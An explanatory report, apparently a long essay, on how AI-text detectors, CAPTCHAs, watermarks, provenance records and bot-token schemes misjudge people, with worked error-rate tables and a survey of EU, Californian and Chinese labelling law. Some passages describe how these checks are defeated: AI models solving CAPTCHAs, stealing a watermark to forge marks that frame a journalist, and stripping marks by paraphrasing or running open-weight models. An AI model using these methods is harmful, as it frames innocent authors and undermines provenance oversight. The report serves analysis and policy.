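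It is unclear how often operators lower their thresholds in response to new models. The leading text detectors seem to be tuned for a low false positive rate. Isley and colleagues note that developers typically calibrate detectors to flag few human texts, even though the detectors then miss more AI text. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track accepted a similar tradeoff when they chose Pangram's shorter windows. A website under attack might accept more false positives, because each missed bot can do immediate damage.

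### More machine-made cases

AI-written text and bot traffic are becoming more common, which makes a larger share of flags correct. In the admissions data, the proportion of applicants with at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written has grown by about 20 percentage points a year since 2023. Cloudflare's chief executive put bots at around 56% of web traffic in June 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). A bot can send many requests, so bots may make up a much smaller share of visitors.

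Some automated traffic comes from AI agents that shop or fill in forms for real customers. A filter that blocks such an agent correctly identifies a program but may still turn away a legitimate customer.

Schnell also works out what happens to the detector described earlier, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, when half of all essays are AI-written:

| Of 10,000 essays | 1% AI-written | 50% AI-written |
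|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Human essays flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 95% |
| Chance that an honest essay is flagged | 5% | 5% |

The last row doesn't change, because other students' submissions don't affect how the detector scores an honest student's work. But they do affect whether a panel believes that student after a flag. In the first class, honest students wrote 84% of the flagged essays, so a panel has good reason to believe a denial. In the second, they wrote only 5%, so the same student will find it much harder to be believed.

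A higher base rate of AI text also gives operators a reason to lower the threshold. With the scores above and AI text averaging 4, an operator who wants the fewest total errors should set the threshold at 3.15 if 1% of texts are AI-written, which flags 0.08% of human texts. If half are AI-written, the best threshold is 2, which flags 2.3%. An honest writer's risk of being flagged rises almost 30-fold, even with the same detector and AI model.

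### More checks

The number of checks has grown quickly. Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore, in *The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, a Cloudflare post from February 2026, report how often the company's Turnstile widget and challenge pages appear:

| Year | Challenges per day |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.14 billion |
| 2024 | 3 billion |
| 2025 | 5.35 billion |
| Early 2026 | 7.67 billion |

The total is now 3.6 times what it was in 2023. If half of these challenges went to people and 0.2% of those people failed, as in the study of students at Irvine, wrongful refusals would have risen from about 2.1 million to 7.7 million a day with no change in the error rate. The real figure could be very different, since the post doesn't report how many people fail.

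The growth also doesn't mean each person faces 3.6 times as many checks. Some of the increase may come from more websites using Cloudflare, and bots receive many of the challenges. Bacevicius and colleagues attribute the growth to more bot attacks and to customers spending more on security. They expect more checks to frustrate more users.

Some failures come from poor design and have little to do with AI. Cloudflare tested its error messages on eight people in eight countries and found that red backgrounds made them feel they had failed. They often gave up, even when a retry would have solved the problem. The company has since replaced long technical warnings with short messages and a link to instructions. One such message tells users that their device's clock is wrong.

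The risk also grows for students as schools check more of their essays, and for newcomers to personhood schemes as enrolment rises.

Readers also check for AI informally. Isley and colleagues asked staff at an admissions programme that used no detector to judge a sample of essays, about half of which GPTZero classed as human-written. Of the essays that staff thought more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero classed 68% as AI. These figures imply that staff wrongly suspected about a third of the human essays.

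Staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' measured quality and GPTZero's result. Suspicion alone may therefore lower an honest applicant's marks, and the applicant would never see a flag to contest. Such suspicion will probably become more common as AI-written essays do.

### Puzzles that resist AI

A text detector can improve without writers having to do anything more. But once programs can solve a CAPTCHA puzzle, the site has to replace it, and people have to solve the new one.

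AI now matches people on many common types of puzzle used in personhood checks. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 types. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly require recognising something in a picture, and did so at about the speed and cost of a person. They had much more trouble with puzzles that require exact positions, several steps of spatial reasoning or comparisons between frames.

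*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on ten puzzle types. Four read distorted text perfectly, whereas the online workers in the earlier comparison of puzzle types were 50% to 84% accurate. The human and AI tests used different puzzles and scoring, but distorted text no longer separates people from machines. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% across all ten types, but only 62% on harder versions of five of them.

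Song and colleagues then accepted an answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it also looked plausible. On the eight types with this extra check, Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. These results give websites a reason to judge how visitors click and drag as well as what they answer. Like the hidden scores described earlier, such a check could exclude people who navigate by keyboard, even when their answers are right.

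Other researchers have designed puzzles to defeat AI. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) created 27 types, including moving jigsaws and shapes visible only through motion. They kept only types that people had passed more than 90% of the time in a small pilot.

| Who attempted the new puzzles | Passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, the best AI model tested | 5.9% |
| People with a computing background | 98.8% |
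| Eight people without one | 85.2% |
| The one participant aged 80 to 90 | 66.7% |

People without a computing background failed about 12 times as often as those with one. The oldest participant failed 9 of 27 puzzles, compared with 5 for the next-lowest scorer, but a difference based on one person could be chance. Even so, the 85% success rate on the new puzzles is no worse than the 81% that online workers achieved on reCAPTCHA's images, so the new puzzles aren't clearly harder than existing ones.

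The puzzles seem to take people longer than reCAPTCHA's images. The group with a computing background averaged 31 seconds per puzzle and two minutes on the slowest type, while online workers took 15 to 26 seconds on reCAPTCHA's images.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can place a heavier burden on disabled people and suggest offering tests that use other senses, but they don't report whether any of the testers had a disability. The puzzles are visual, so a blind person would need a different test, and if that test were easier, bots could take it too.

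Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, proposes tests that use letters drawn with keyboard characters, and questions about recordings with background noise or overlapping voices. No model solved any of the drawn-letter puzzles, and those that could process audio did only modestly better than chance on the recordings. Chong says most people can read the letters, but a screen reader would read out a long string of slashes and dashes. Chong acknowledges that the overlapping voices may also be hard for people listening in a second language.

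All these designs may resist AI only temporarily. The models tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the 5.9% pass rate probably understates what AI can do now. If current models can solve these puzzles too, their replacements will have to rely on an even narrower set of human abilities, which more people are likely to lack.

### Changes in human writing

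A detector that isn't updated can flag more people over time simply because human writing changes. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this with abstracts written before ChatGPT. They imagined that language models had become widespread in 2010, so developers couldn't be sure that any later writing was human. They trained a classifier on human abstracts from 2010 and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on sentences from later years.

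The classifier wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020, an increase caused by ordinary changes in scientific writing. One possible reason is that the AI rewrites came from a recent model, whose vocabulary is closer to that of 2020 than 2010.

These rates are for single sentences and a small classifier, so they are a poor guide to a commercial product's absolute error rate on a whole essay. The drift may still distort research. A popular method that uses word frequencies to estimate how much of a field's writing is AI-generated put the AI share of the human-written sentences at 2.3% in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020.

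Regular retraining seems to have limited the problem so far. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on 2020 abstracts and ran them on abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The increase in AI use these classifiers estimated was more than three times as large as the estimate from a version that adapted to each year's unlabelled text. Pangram's estimate was close to the adapted version's. But retraining needs recent human text, and developers can't assume that text published after 2022 was written by humans. They could pay people to write under supervision, although paid writing may differ from ordinary writing.

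People may also pick up vocabulary and phrasing from the AI text they read, which Ren and colleagues expect to make human and AI writing more alike. This would be worse than ordinary drift, because retraining a detector can't help once the differences are gone. Some writers, such as the ghostwriter Sally McGraw, are deliberately trying to write less like AI.

Evidence from recent documents is hard to interpret. *Style as a Confound* compares manuscripts by non-native writers from before and after ChatGPT became widespread. The old RoBERTa detector flagged 92.7% of the earlier manuscripts and 96.4% of the later ones. As with the recent research abstracts that Pangram flagged, either the later writers wrote more like AI or some used it.

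A better test would run one unchanged detector, at a fixed threshold, on writing from successive years that is known to be human. Supervised handwritten exams would be suitable if an exam board had kept scripts from before 2022 and the questions, length and mix of students had stayed similar. The scripts from before 2022 would show how fast the error rate rises through ordinary changes in writing, and a faster rise afterwards would suggest that AI had influenced how people write. Running the newest detector on the same scripts would show whether retraining had kept up with these changes.

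The test would have to be as large as the comparison of native writers and learners outlined earlier, with more than 20,000 scripts from each year. Exams would also show only how people write by hand under time pressure. Someone who reads and edits AI text all day may have absorbed its style and use more of it in emails and reports than a student does in an exam.

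## Can watermarks, signed records and tokens spare people from being misjudged?

AI-text detectors rely only on the writing itself, while watermarks, signed records and access tokens are separate evidence that someone adds deliberately. These marks and tokens can make chance errors extremely rare, and they don't penalise a language learner's simple prose. But people can still be misjudged if they lack a mark that others expect, or if their own work ends up with a mark meant for machine output.

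### Marking the machine, the person or the work

An AI company can take on the work of identifying machine output by marking what its software produces, for example with a hidden pattern in a chatbot's text or a digital signature on a bot's web requests. An item without a mark could have come from a person or a machine, because much software adds no marks.

Alternatively, people can supply the mark, using a personhood credential or a camera that signs its photographs. They then have to obtain and look after the credential, and a website may treat anyone without one as a machine.

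Writers can also record their writing process, usually as a version history or keystroke log. This puts the burden on the writer, who has to start recording before anyone has accused them. An institution that expects records may treat a missing one as evidence of machine authorship, which it isn't. Some authors faced this risk when the NeurIPS chairs asked for version histories. Logs can also mislead, because dictation software enters text in blocks, which may look like pasting.

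Whether machines or people carry the mark makes a large difference to anyone without one. Suppose that people made 500 of 1,000 items, machines made the other 500, and the marks are never wrong. The table shows the share of unmarked items that come from people.

| Share of the group that carries the mark | Unmarked items that are human, if machines carry the mark | Unmarked items that are human, if people carry the mark |
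|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 91% | 9% |

Marking machines is safer for honest people than marking humans, because an unmarked person looks more human as more machines carry marks, but more like a machine as other people adopt them. This protection depends on most machine output carrying a mark, and someone who wants to cheat will look for a tool that doesn't add one.

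### A text watermark as a statistical test

The best-known text watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. It works in three steps:

1. Before the model picks each word, the software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to sort the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. It makes the green words slightly more likely, and the model then picks a word as usual.
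3. A detector that has the key rebuilds the lists for a finished text and counts the green words.

A person who doesn't know the key will pick green words about half the time. If a text has *N* words, *G* of them green, and chance alone would make a share *γ* green, the test statistic is:

*z* = (*G* − *γN*) / √(*Nγ*(1 − *γ*))

In a text of 200 words, chance would produce about 100 green ones. If the detector finds 130, then *z* = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. On the usual normal approximation, a human text would score this high about once in 90,000 times. Exact binomial probabilities are slightly higher at this count:

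| Green words out of 200 | Chance that a human text has at least this many |
|---|---|
| 110 | 9% |
| 120 | 1 in 350 |
| 130 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 140 | 1 in 130 million |

The operator of a watermark detector can set the false positive rate in advance by choosing how many green words a text must contain to be flagged. The makers of ordinary detectors can only estimate theirs from samples of human writing.

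The secret lists also don't depend on writing style. A small vocabulary or a formal tone doesn't make green words more likely, so the test shouldn't flag second-language or autistic writers more often than other writers.

Predictable sentences weaken a watermark. After "I look forward to hearing from", a model will almost always choose "you", even if the watermark favours other words. A detector based on perplexity treats that predictability as evidence of AI, so it can wrongly flag a person who uses stock phrases. With a watermark detector, stock phrases only reduce the evidence of AI, so they lead to missed AI text rather than false accusations.

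Google has used a related method on text from its Gemini models since 2024. OpenAI developed a text watermark but held it back, explaining in 2024 that it might stigmatise the use of AI by non-native English speakers. That concern is about people whose text is correctly flagged, such as learners who openly use a chatbot to improve their English. Fluent writers don't need that help, so their text wouldn't carry the mark.

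### How a watermark can still accuse a person

The calculation assumes that every word is a separate coin toss, which is not true when phrases repeat. The same previous word always produces the same lists, so a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time. Suppose a person writes a 200-word product page in which one ten-word phrase appears ten times. Those 100 words amount to about ten coin tosses, each counted ten times. The chance of at least 130 green words rises from 1 in 75,000 to about 1 in 27. A detector can prevent this by counting each distinct pair of neighbouring words only once.

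The same problem can occur across several texts. If a writer's favourite phrases happen to be green under a company's key, all of that writer's essays will score a little too high. Checking for many companies' watermarks also raises the chance of a false flag. If a school tests each essay for 20 watermarks, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of human essays will be falsely flagged at least once.

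Forgery is more serious because it can be deliberate. Someone who collects enough of a model's output can work out which words it favours after which others and write watermarked text without the key. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that they could do this for under $50 with a success rate above 80%. An attacker could lightly reword a journalist's article so that it carries the watermark, publish that version under the journalist's name and then "expose" it as AI-written.

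The low false positive rate could make such a forgery more convincing. The figure of 1 in 75,000 measures only the chance of a coincidence, so a disciplinary panel would need other evidence to rule out that someone planted the mark.

A genuine watermark can also end up in honest work, such as an essay about chatbots that quotes long passages of their output. A model that only corrects spelling chooses few words, so it will probably leave a weak mark or none, but a model that rewrites every paragraph can leave a strong one. The mark is evidence that a machine chose many of the words, but it can't show who supplied the argument.

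Machine text evades watermark checks mainly by coming from models that don't add watermarks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the watermarking step, and paraphrasing can remove the watermark from other text. A school that finds no watermark therefore can't conclude that a person wrote the essay. If it then runs an ordinary detector on every unmarked essay, honest students face the same risk of being wrongly flagged as they did without watermarks.

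### Signed metadata and Meta's label

The leading provenance record for photographs, video and documents is C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program writes a short history of the file, such as "captured by this camera" or "edited with this tool". It then adds a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

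A photographer whose camera supports C2PA can use its signed record to answer an accusation that a picture is AI-generated. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the recorded history is complete or that the scene was real, since the camera will also sign a photograph of an AI image on a screen. Screenshots don't copy the record and many websites remove it on upload, so a picture without one could come from any source.

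An accurate record can lead to a wrong label. In May 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads images whose metadata pointed to AI. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. One was a basketball picture by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, who suspected that Adobe's cropping tool was responsible. The news site PetaPixel found that removing a small speck with Photoshop's AI fill tool was enough to trigger the label.

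In those cases the metadata was often correct, because the photographer had used an AI tool. Meta's mistake was to label any use of AI with a phrase that most people would read as "a machine made this picture". In July, Meta acknowledged that retouching tools had triggered the label and renamed it "AI info". In September, it moved the label into a menu if AI had only edited the image. The photographers had no say in the original wording, and some probably didn't know that their software had added metadata to the file.

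### What the labelling laws protect

Three major laws now deal with marks on AI content, but they mainly protect audiences from being deceived by AI and do much less for human authors whose work is mislabeled as AI-generated.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 50 | AI Transparency Act | Labelling measures of 2025 |
| Start date for AI companies | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026, after a delay | 1 September 2025 |
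| Covers ordinary text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Platforms must look for traces of AI | No | No, but they must read provenance data from 2027 | Yes |

**European Union.** Article 50 requires AI providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, and to make that content detectable. The later date, set by a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, applies only to systems that were on the market before 2 August (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The extension did not cover the other transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

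AI companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list, but the law applies whether or not a company signs.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on most content that can spread online. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reads the code's references to provenance standards as including C2PA. The code requires only a watermark for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and no mark for passages under 200 tokens.

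Several of the code's rules could help someone who faces a false accusation:

- A detection result must state whether it rests on metadata, a watermark or something else, where this is technically feasible.
- Users can download a signed copy of the result, with a timestamp and a hash of the content. A student could then check that the university had tested the right version of an essay.
- Companies must test whether their tools can recognise a mark that someone has copied or altered to misrepresent where content came from.
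- They must also test their detectors on content that their own systems did not produce.

The code requires "low error rates" but sets no maximum, and until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can test against their own. A company could claim to comply whether its watermark wrongly flags 1 human text in 100 or 1 in a million.

Access to the detectors could also be unequal. Bontcheva and colleagues allow companies to restrict text-watermark detection to verified experts because the results may be misleading. Educational institutions are on the list of eligible experts, but individual students and authors are not. A university could therefore run a check that the student cannot repeat. There is a case for the restriction, since it also makes it harder for forgers to test fake marks, but a fair procedure would have to give the accused person access through the institution.

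Bontcheva and colleagues also judge that forensic detection, which looks for AI traces in unmarked content, is too immature to meet the Act's requirements. This means a company can't comply by offering such a detector instead of a mark. Their judgement covers images, audio and video as well as text, so it doesn't contradict the low error rates of the best text detectors.

Marks are harder to interpret when a person and a machine both contributed to the work. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act count content as synthetic even if it includes human-made material. The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. A spelling corrector should therefore add no mark, while a chatbot that rewrites a researcher's own argument should. That mark would be correct, but an editor could wrongly take it to mean that the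 argument came from the chatbot.

People can just as easily misread the absence of a visible label. Organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest normally have to label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An unlabelled news article may therefore be entirely machine-written.

For visible labels, the code distinguishes "AI generated" from "AI modified", which Meta's first label did not. Organisations that sign this part must review substantiated reports of incorrect labels and correct breaches without undue delay. But this covers only the labels on their own deepfakes and published text, so it gives no appeal to a student whose university misreads a watermark. Data protection law or the EU's rules for online platforms might help in some cases. Under the platform rules, users can challenge a decision to remove or demote a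 post, but a label alone may not count as such a decision.

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate. They must also offer a free public tool that checks whether content came from those systems. The act doesn't cover text, so it has no effect on someone accused of using AI to write an essay.

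A photographer can run the tool on their own picture, an advantage over the EU's restricted text detectors. But a negative result only shows that the tool found no sign of that one company's system. Providers must collect feedback on how well their tools work, though the act gives a wrongly labelled author no individual right to a correction. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users attach a record of the device and time to what they capture. This would help people prove that a picture is real, but it could also make photographs from older cameras look suspicious.

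**China.** The Chinese measures go furthest in labelling uncertain cases. Platforms have to sort posts into three categories:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the content as "suspected" AI-generated.

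The "suspected" category can turn a detector's false positive into a public label on a person's work. The word expresses doubt, but readers may not treat "suspected" very differently from "confirmed", and the label stays on the author's work until the doubt is resolved. On a large platform, even a very accurate detector would put that label on many posts written by people.

The measures ban forging or maliciously removing marks, which offers some protection against being framed. They include no appeal procedure for authors whose posts a platform wrongly suspects of being AI-generated, so those authors have to rely on the platform's own complaints process.

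### Signed bots

These marks don't identify the software behind a page visit. The European Commission's guidelines exclude an AI agent's web requests from the marking duty because people aren't meant to read those requests. Internet companies are instead developing ways for bots to identify themselves.

With Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website checks the signature to identify the operator. Older ways of identifying bots are less reliable, since any program can claim in its request to be Google's crawler. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare already sign requests from their platforms.

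Only crawlers sign their requests, so people don't have to do anything. A site can recognize a signed crawler without guessing and give it its own limit. But abusive bots have no reason to sign, so the unsigned traffic will still include both people and the bots that sites most want to block. Filters will still misjudge some of those people.

Signing also lets websites discriminate between operators, for example by admitting Google's crawler and blocking a small competitor's. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a way to avoid this. A bot registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the bot's operator meets some requirement, such as being a registered company. The bot can then prove to a website that the anchor has approved it without revealing which of the anchor's clients it is.

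Each proof includes a tag that stays the same for one bot at one site during a set period. The site can therefore spot a bot that tries to reuse an approval, but it can't track the bot across the web by comparing tags with other sites. After accepting the proof, the site issues a second credential with a usage limit.

This could help people who share an IP address with a bot, because the site could count the bot's requests separately instead of slowing down everyone at that address. But because bots stay anonymous, a site can't block or audit a particular one. Rescorla and Barnes also acknowledge that if registration is cheap, a bot can collect several credentials. They describe the draft as early work that has not yet had significant security analysis.

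### Judging behaviour instead of humanity

Cloudflare argues that websites should check whether a visitor is attacking them, overloading them or gaming their advertisements, rather than whether the visitor is human. In its words, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." For example, a shop may welcome a program that buys concert tickets for a customer but object to a person who commits fraud by hand.

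The argument for giving every visitor the same limit is strong when the problem is the volume of requests. If a site allows everyone 100 requests an hour, mistaking a person for a bot does no harm, because the person still gets 100 requests. Equal limits would also suit people who use screen readers or company proxies, whose traffic can look automated.

The argument is weaker where a service needs to count people, as an online vote does. Dating sites and forums with one account per member also need to check more than a visitor's behaviour. Judging behaviour also produces its own false positives. A researcher who opens 300 pages in an hour may resemble a scraper, and a rule against fast browsing would misjudge them even though it doesn't test whether they are human.

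Cloudflare describes web access as a choice of two out of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. No widely used system achieves all three. Today's web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. Logging in with a large company's account makes visitors accountable but reveals who they are.

### Private Access Control Tokens

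On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a project with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify to combine anonymity with accountability. Trouton (2025), at Google, had proposed the idea in December 2025 for a meeting of a web-standards group on fraud. PACT was still not in operation on 31 July 2026 (Manic, 2026).

Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes the design in most detail:

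1. A service that already has a relationship with someone gives their browser a batch of endorsements. Mozilla calls this service an Anchor. It might be a site where the person has a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing.
2. When the person visits a new website, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential. The exchange is with a Moderator, which sets the site's rate limits and may be the site itself. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts vouched for the visitor, but not which one.
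3. The credential contains a hidden allowance. On each visit, the browser proves that some of it is left. The Moderator can raise the allowance after good behaviour or lower it after abuse, without seeing the total or learning who the visitor is.

If a VPN company acted as an Anchor, a site could limit each subscriber separately instead of slowing down everyone who shares the address. The same method might also help households that share an address through their internet provider, if someone vouches for them.

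An earlier system, Privacy Pass, lets people prove anonymously that they have already solved a CAPTCHA. But once a site has issued someone 100 tokens, it can't easily cancel the unused ones if that person turns out to be abusive. The adjustable allowance is meant to solve this.

The allowance could also spread one site's misjudgement of a person to other sites. Mozilla explains that if several sites share a Moderator, bad behaviour on one reduces access to all of them. Anonymity would make an appeal difficult, because the Moderator can't look up the person's past visits to see what went wrong. The person might be able to start again with a new endorsement, but Anchors are supposed to give these out sparingly.

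Cloudflare also promises more than Mozilla's design can deliver when it says the tokens can prove that a human is "in the loop". In Mozilla's account, an endorsement only shows that someone holds something costly to obtain in bulk. A company could buy 50 subscriptions and receive 50 allowances for its bots. This is acceptable for limiting traffic, since the cost rises with the number of bots, but it doesn't show that a person is present.

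### Who decides which visitors to trust

The main objection to PACT concerns the Anchors. ai.rud.is, a blog whose author measures internet traffic, accepts most of the cryptography but points out that nobody has settled who may issue tokens. Google and Microsoft would be obvious choices because they already hold accounts for very many people. TechSpot notes that Cloudflare's description of sites with "strong knowledge of personhood" is also unclear.

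Mozilla wants any website to be able to act as an Anchor, and each Moderator to choose which Anchors it trusts. But because a Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, it has to give all newcomers the same starting allowance. In practice, that allowance has to be low enough for the weakest Anchor it trusts, which gives Moderators a reason to drop small or unfamiliar ones. Mozilla acknowledges this danger and proposes anonymous statistics on how much abuse comes through each Anchor. Rescorla and Barnes describe a similar pressure in their system for bots, which is easiest to use if there are only a few anchors.

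Even an optional token can become a requirement without anyone deciding to make it one. The ai.rud.is post calls this a ratchet. At first, a token just lets its holder skip a puzzle. As more people carry one, visitors without one are more likely to be bots, so each site treats them a little more strictly. The table at the start of this section illustrates the size of the effect. On a site where half the visitors are bots without tokens, people make up 50% of the tokenless visitors if nobody has a token, but only 9% if 90% of people do.

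Those left out could include Tor users, people with old devices or unusual browsers, and the operators of archives and research tools. Attempts to stop fraud might exclude more people. If people begin to sell tokens, issuers may require a chip in the device to prove that the device is genuine, as Apple's Private Access Tokens already do. Cloudflare itself warns that this requirement would exclude older devices. It proposes that developers stop if the web becomes inaccessible to people who build their own device or browser.

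The ai.rud.is post proposes many independent issuers, an appeals process for anyone refused a token, and a promise that sites will never penalise visitors without a token. The promise would protect people best, but it would be hard to enforce because each site sets its own thresholds and rarely explains them. The post also questions the urgency, citing a critic, Davi Ottenheimer, who found that Cloudflare's claim of a bot majority was based only on requests for web pages, and that humans still account for about two-thirds of all traffic in the same data.

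Under Mozilla's design, someone without an endorsement could still get a credential by solving a CAPTCHA, creating an account or logging in through another service. At first, they would be no worse off than today. But Mozilla says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, which gives sites a good reason to stop accepting CAPTCHAs.

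## How should a false accusation be weighed against a missed machine?

A flag justifies a penalty only if the work is likely enough to be machine-made. The likelihood required depends on the penalty and on how much worse it is to wrongly penalize a person than to miss a machine.

### Comparing the two costs

Suppose an instructor who has seen a flag puts the probability that a machine wrote the essay at *p*. Let *C*_false be the cost of penalising a person's own work, and *C*_miss the cost of letting machine-made work pass. Penalising the essay has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and letting it pass has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss. Penalising is the better choice only if:

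*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a miss, the probability *p* that the suspect is a machine must exceed 99% to justify an accusation. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to work out how bad either error is on its own.

The ratios in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the action.

| Action | Cost of wronging a person, compared with a miss | Probability needed | Highest tolerable false positive rate |
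|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a student for drafts | a quarter | 20% | 40% |
| Move an email to the spam folder | 10 times | 91% | 1% |
| Give an essay zero | 99 times | 99% | 0.1% |
| Stop a welfare payment | 999 times | 99.9% | 0.01% |

Someone can usually retrieve an email from the spam folder, but a household that loses a welfare payment may go hungry. The last column assumes that machines produce 10% of cases and that the detector catches 90% of those. For essays, 10% is close to one real figure, since *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024.

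People can reasonably disagree about how heavily to weigh a false accusation against a missed machine. The doctoral student expelled by the University of Minnesota also lost a visa, so expulsion may need stronger evidence for an international student than for a local one. Misses also harm people, such as honest students who lose a prize to a machine-written essay.

The detector's score is different from the *p* in this rule. *Who Writes What* reproduces results from the RAID benchmark in which detectors classified text as machine-written at scores of 0.5 or higher. At that threshold, Binoculars flagged no human texts, while GLTR, an older predictability-based tool, flagged 99.3%. At 0.95, GLTR flagged 0.05%. A score of 0.6 would therefore be strong evidence from Binoculars and almost none from GLTR. To estimate *p*, an instructor needs the base rate and the detector's error rates at the chosen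 threshold.

### Fixing the false positive rate first

The same score can mean different things on different detectors, so Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions start with a policy cap, the largest false positive rate they will tolerate. The institution adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap on relevant human texts, then compares how much AI text each detector misses. The table shows the results for the study's 1,992 human passages, with ranges covering text from four AI models.

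| Cap on false positives | AI text missed by Pangram | By Originality.ai | By GPTZero | By RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1–2% | 7–51% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |

GPTZero looks useless when false positives are capped at 0.5% and very good when the cap is 1%. It wrongly flagged about 14 human passages, all with very high scores, but the 0.5% cap allows only 10, so it could meet that cap only by flagging nothing. A difference of about four passages is too small a basis for choosing a product.

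The sample is also too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%, because one flagged passage in 1,992 is already 0.05%. Pangram and Originality.ai both had that rate in the 0.01% row. A detector that flags exactly 10 passages, and so meets the 0.5% cap, could still have a true rate of about 0.9%. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular published audits, similar to banks' stress tests, partly because detectors and AI models keep changing.

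An institution can cap a detector's false positive rate without knowing what share of texts are AI-written, but a detector that meets the cap may still produce flags too unreliable to act on. If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a miss, a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate justifies a penalty only when at least a third of essays are AI-written, even if it catches nearly all of them. The cap also applies to each text, so an honest student's risk of being flagged grows with every essay. To keep that risk below 1% over 40 essays, the cap would have to be about 0.025%, assuming independent errors.

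Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap would also protect students who use AI only for light help, such as grammar correction. Karr and colleagues found little sign of such protection for heavier edits. When Pangram's threshold was raised from 0.4 to 0.6, it still flagged about 80% of the human abstracts that one model had refined. Much higher thresholds might flag fewer of them, but an institution that wants to permit AI editing should include edited texts in the sample it uses to set the cap.

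### An average cap or a cap for every group

A detector can meet a 1% cap on average while flagging one group far more often. Suppose English learners write 10% of the human essays in a university. Detector scores average 0 for other students' own writing, 1 for learners' own writing and 4 for AI text, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The university could apply a 1% cap in three ways:

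| How the cap applies | Other students' essays flagged | Learners' essays flagged | AI essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 0.5% | 5.6% | 8% |
| To each group, with one threshold | 0.04% | 1% | 25% |
| To each group, with separate thresholds | 1% | 1% | 5% from other students, 25% from learners |

With one threshold for all students, protecting language learners from false accusations triples the number of missed AI essays. Separate thresholds avoid most of that increase, but a learner who cheats is then five times as likely to go undetected as another student who cheats. The university would also have to record each student's language background and treat students differently because of it.

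Capping the false-positive rate for every individual could let far more AI text go undetected. If even one student's writing is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI output, the inequality from Garland described earlier implies that a detector with a 1% cap for every student can catch at most 6% of AI essays. A university can't promise every student a 1% limit from text alone, but it can check the rate for groups. By the rule for zero counts, a test of about 600 independent human-written essays from a group would support a cap of 0.5% if none were flagged.

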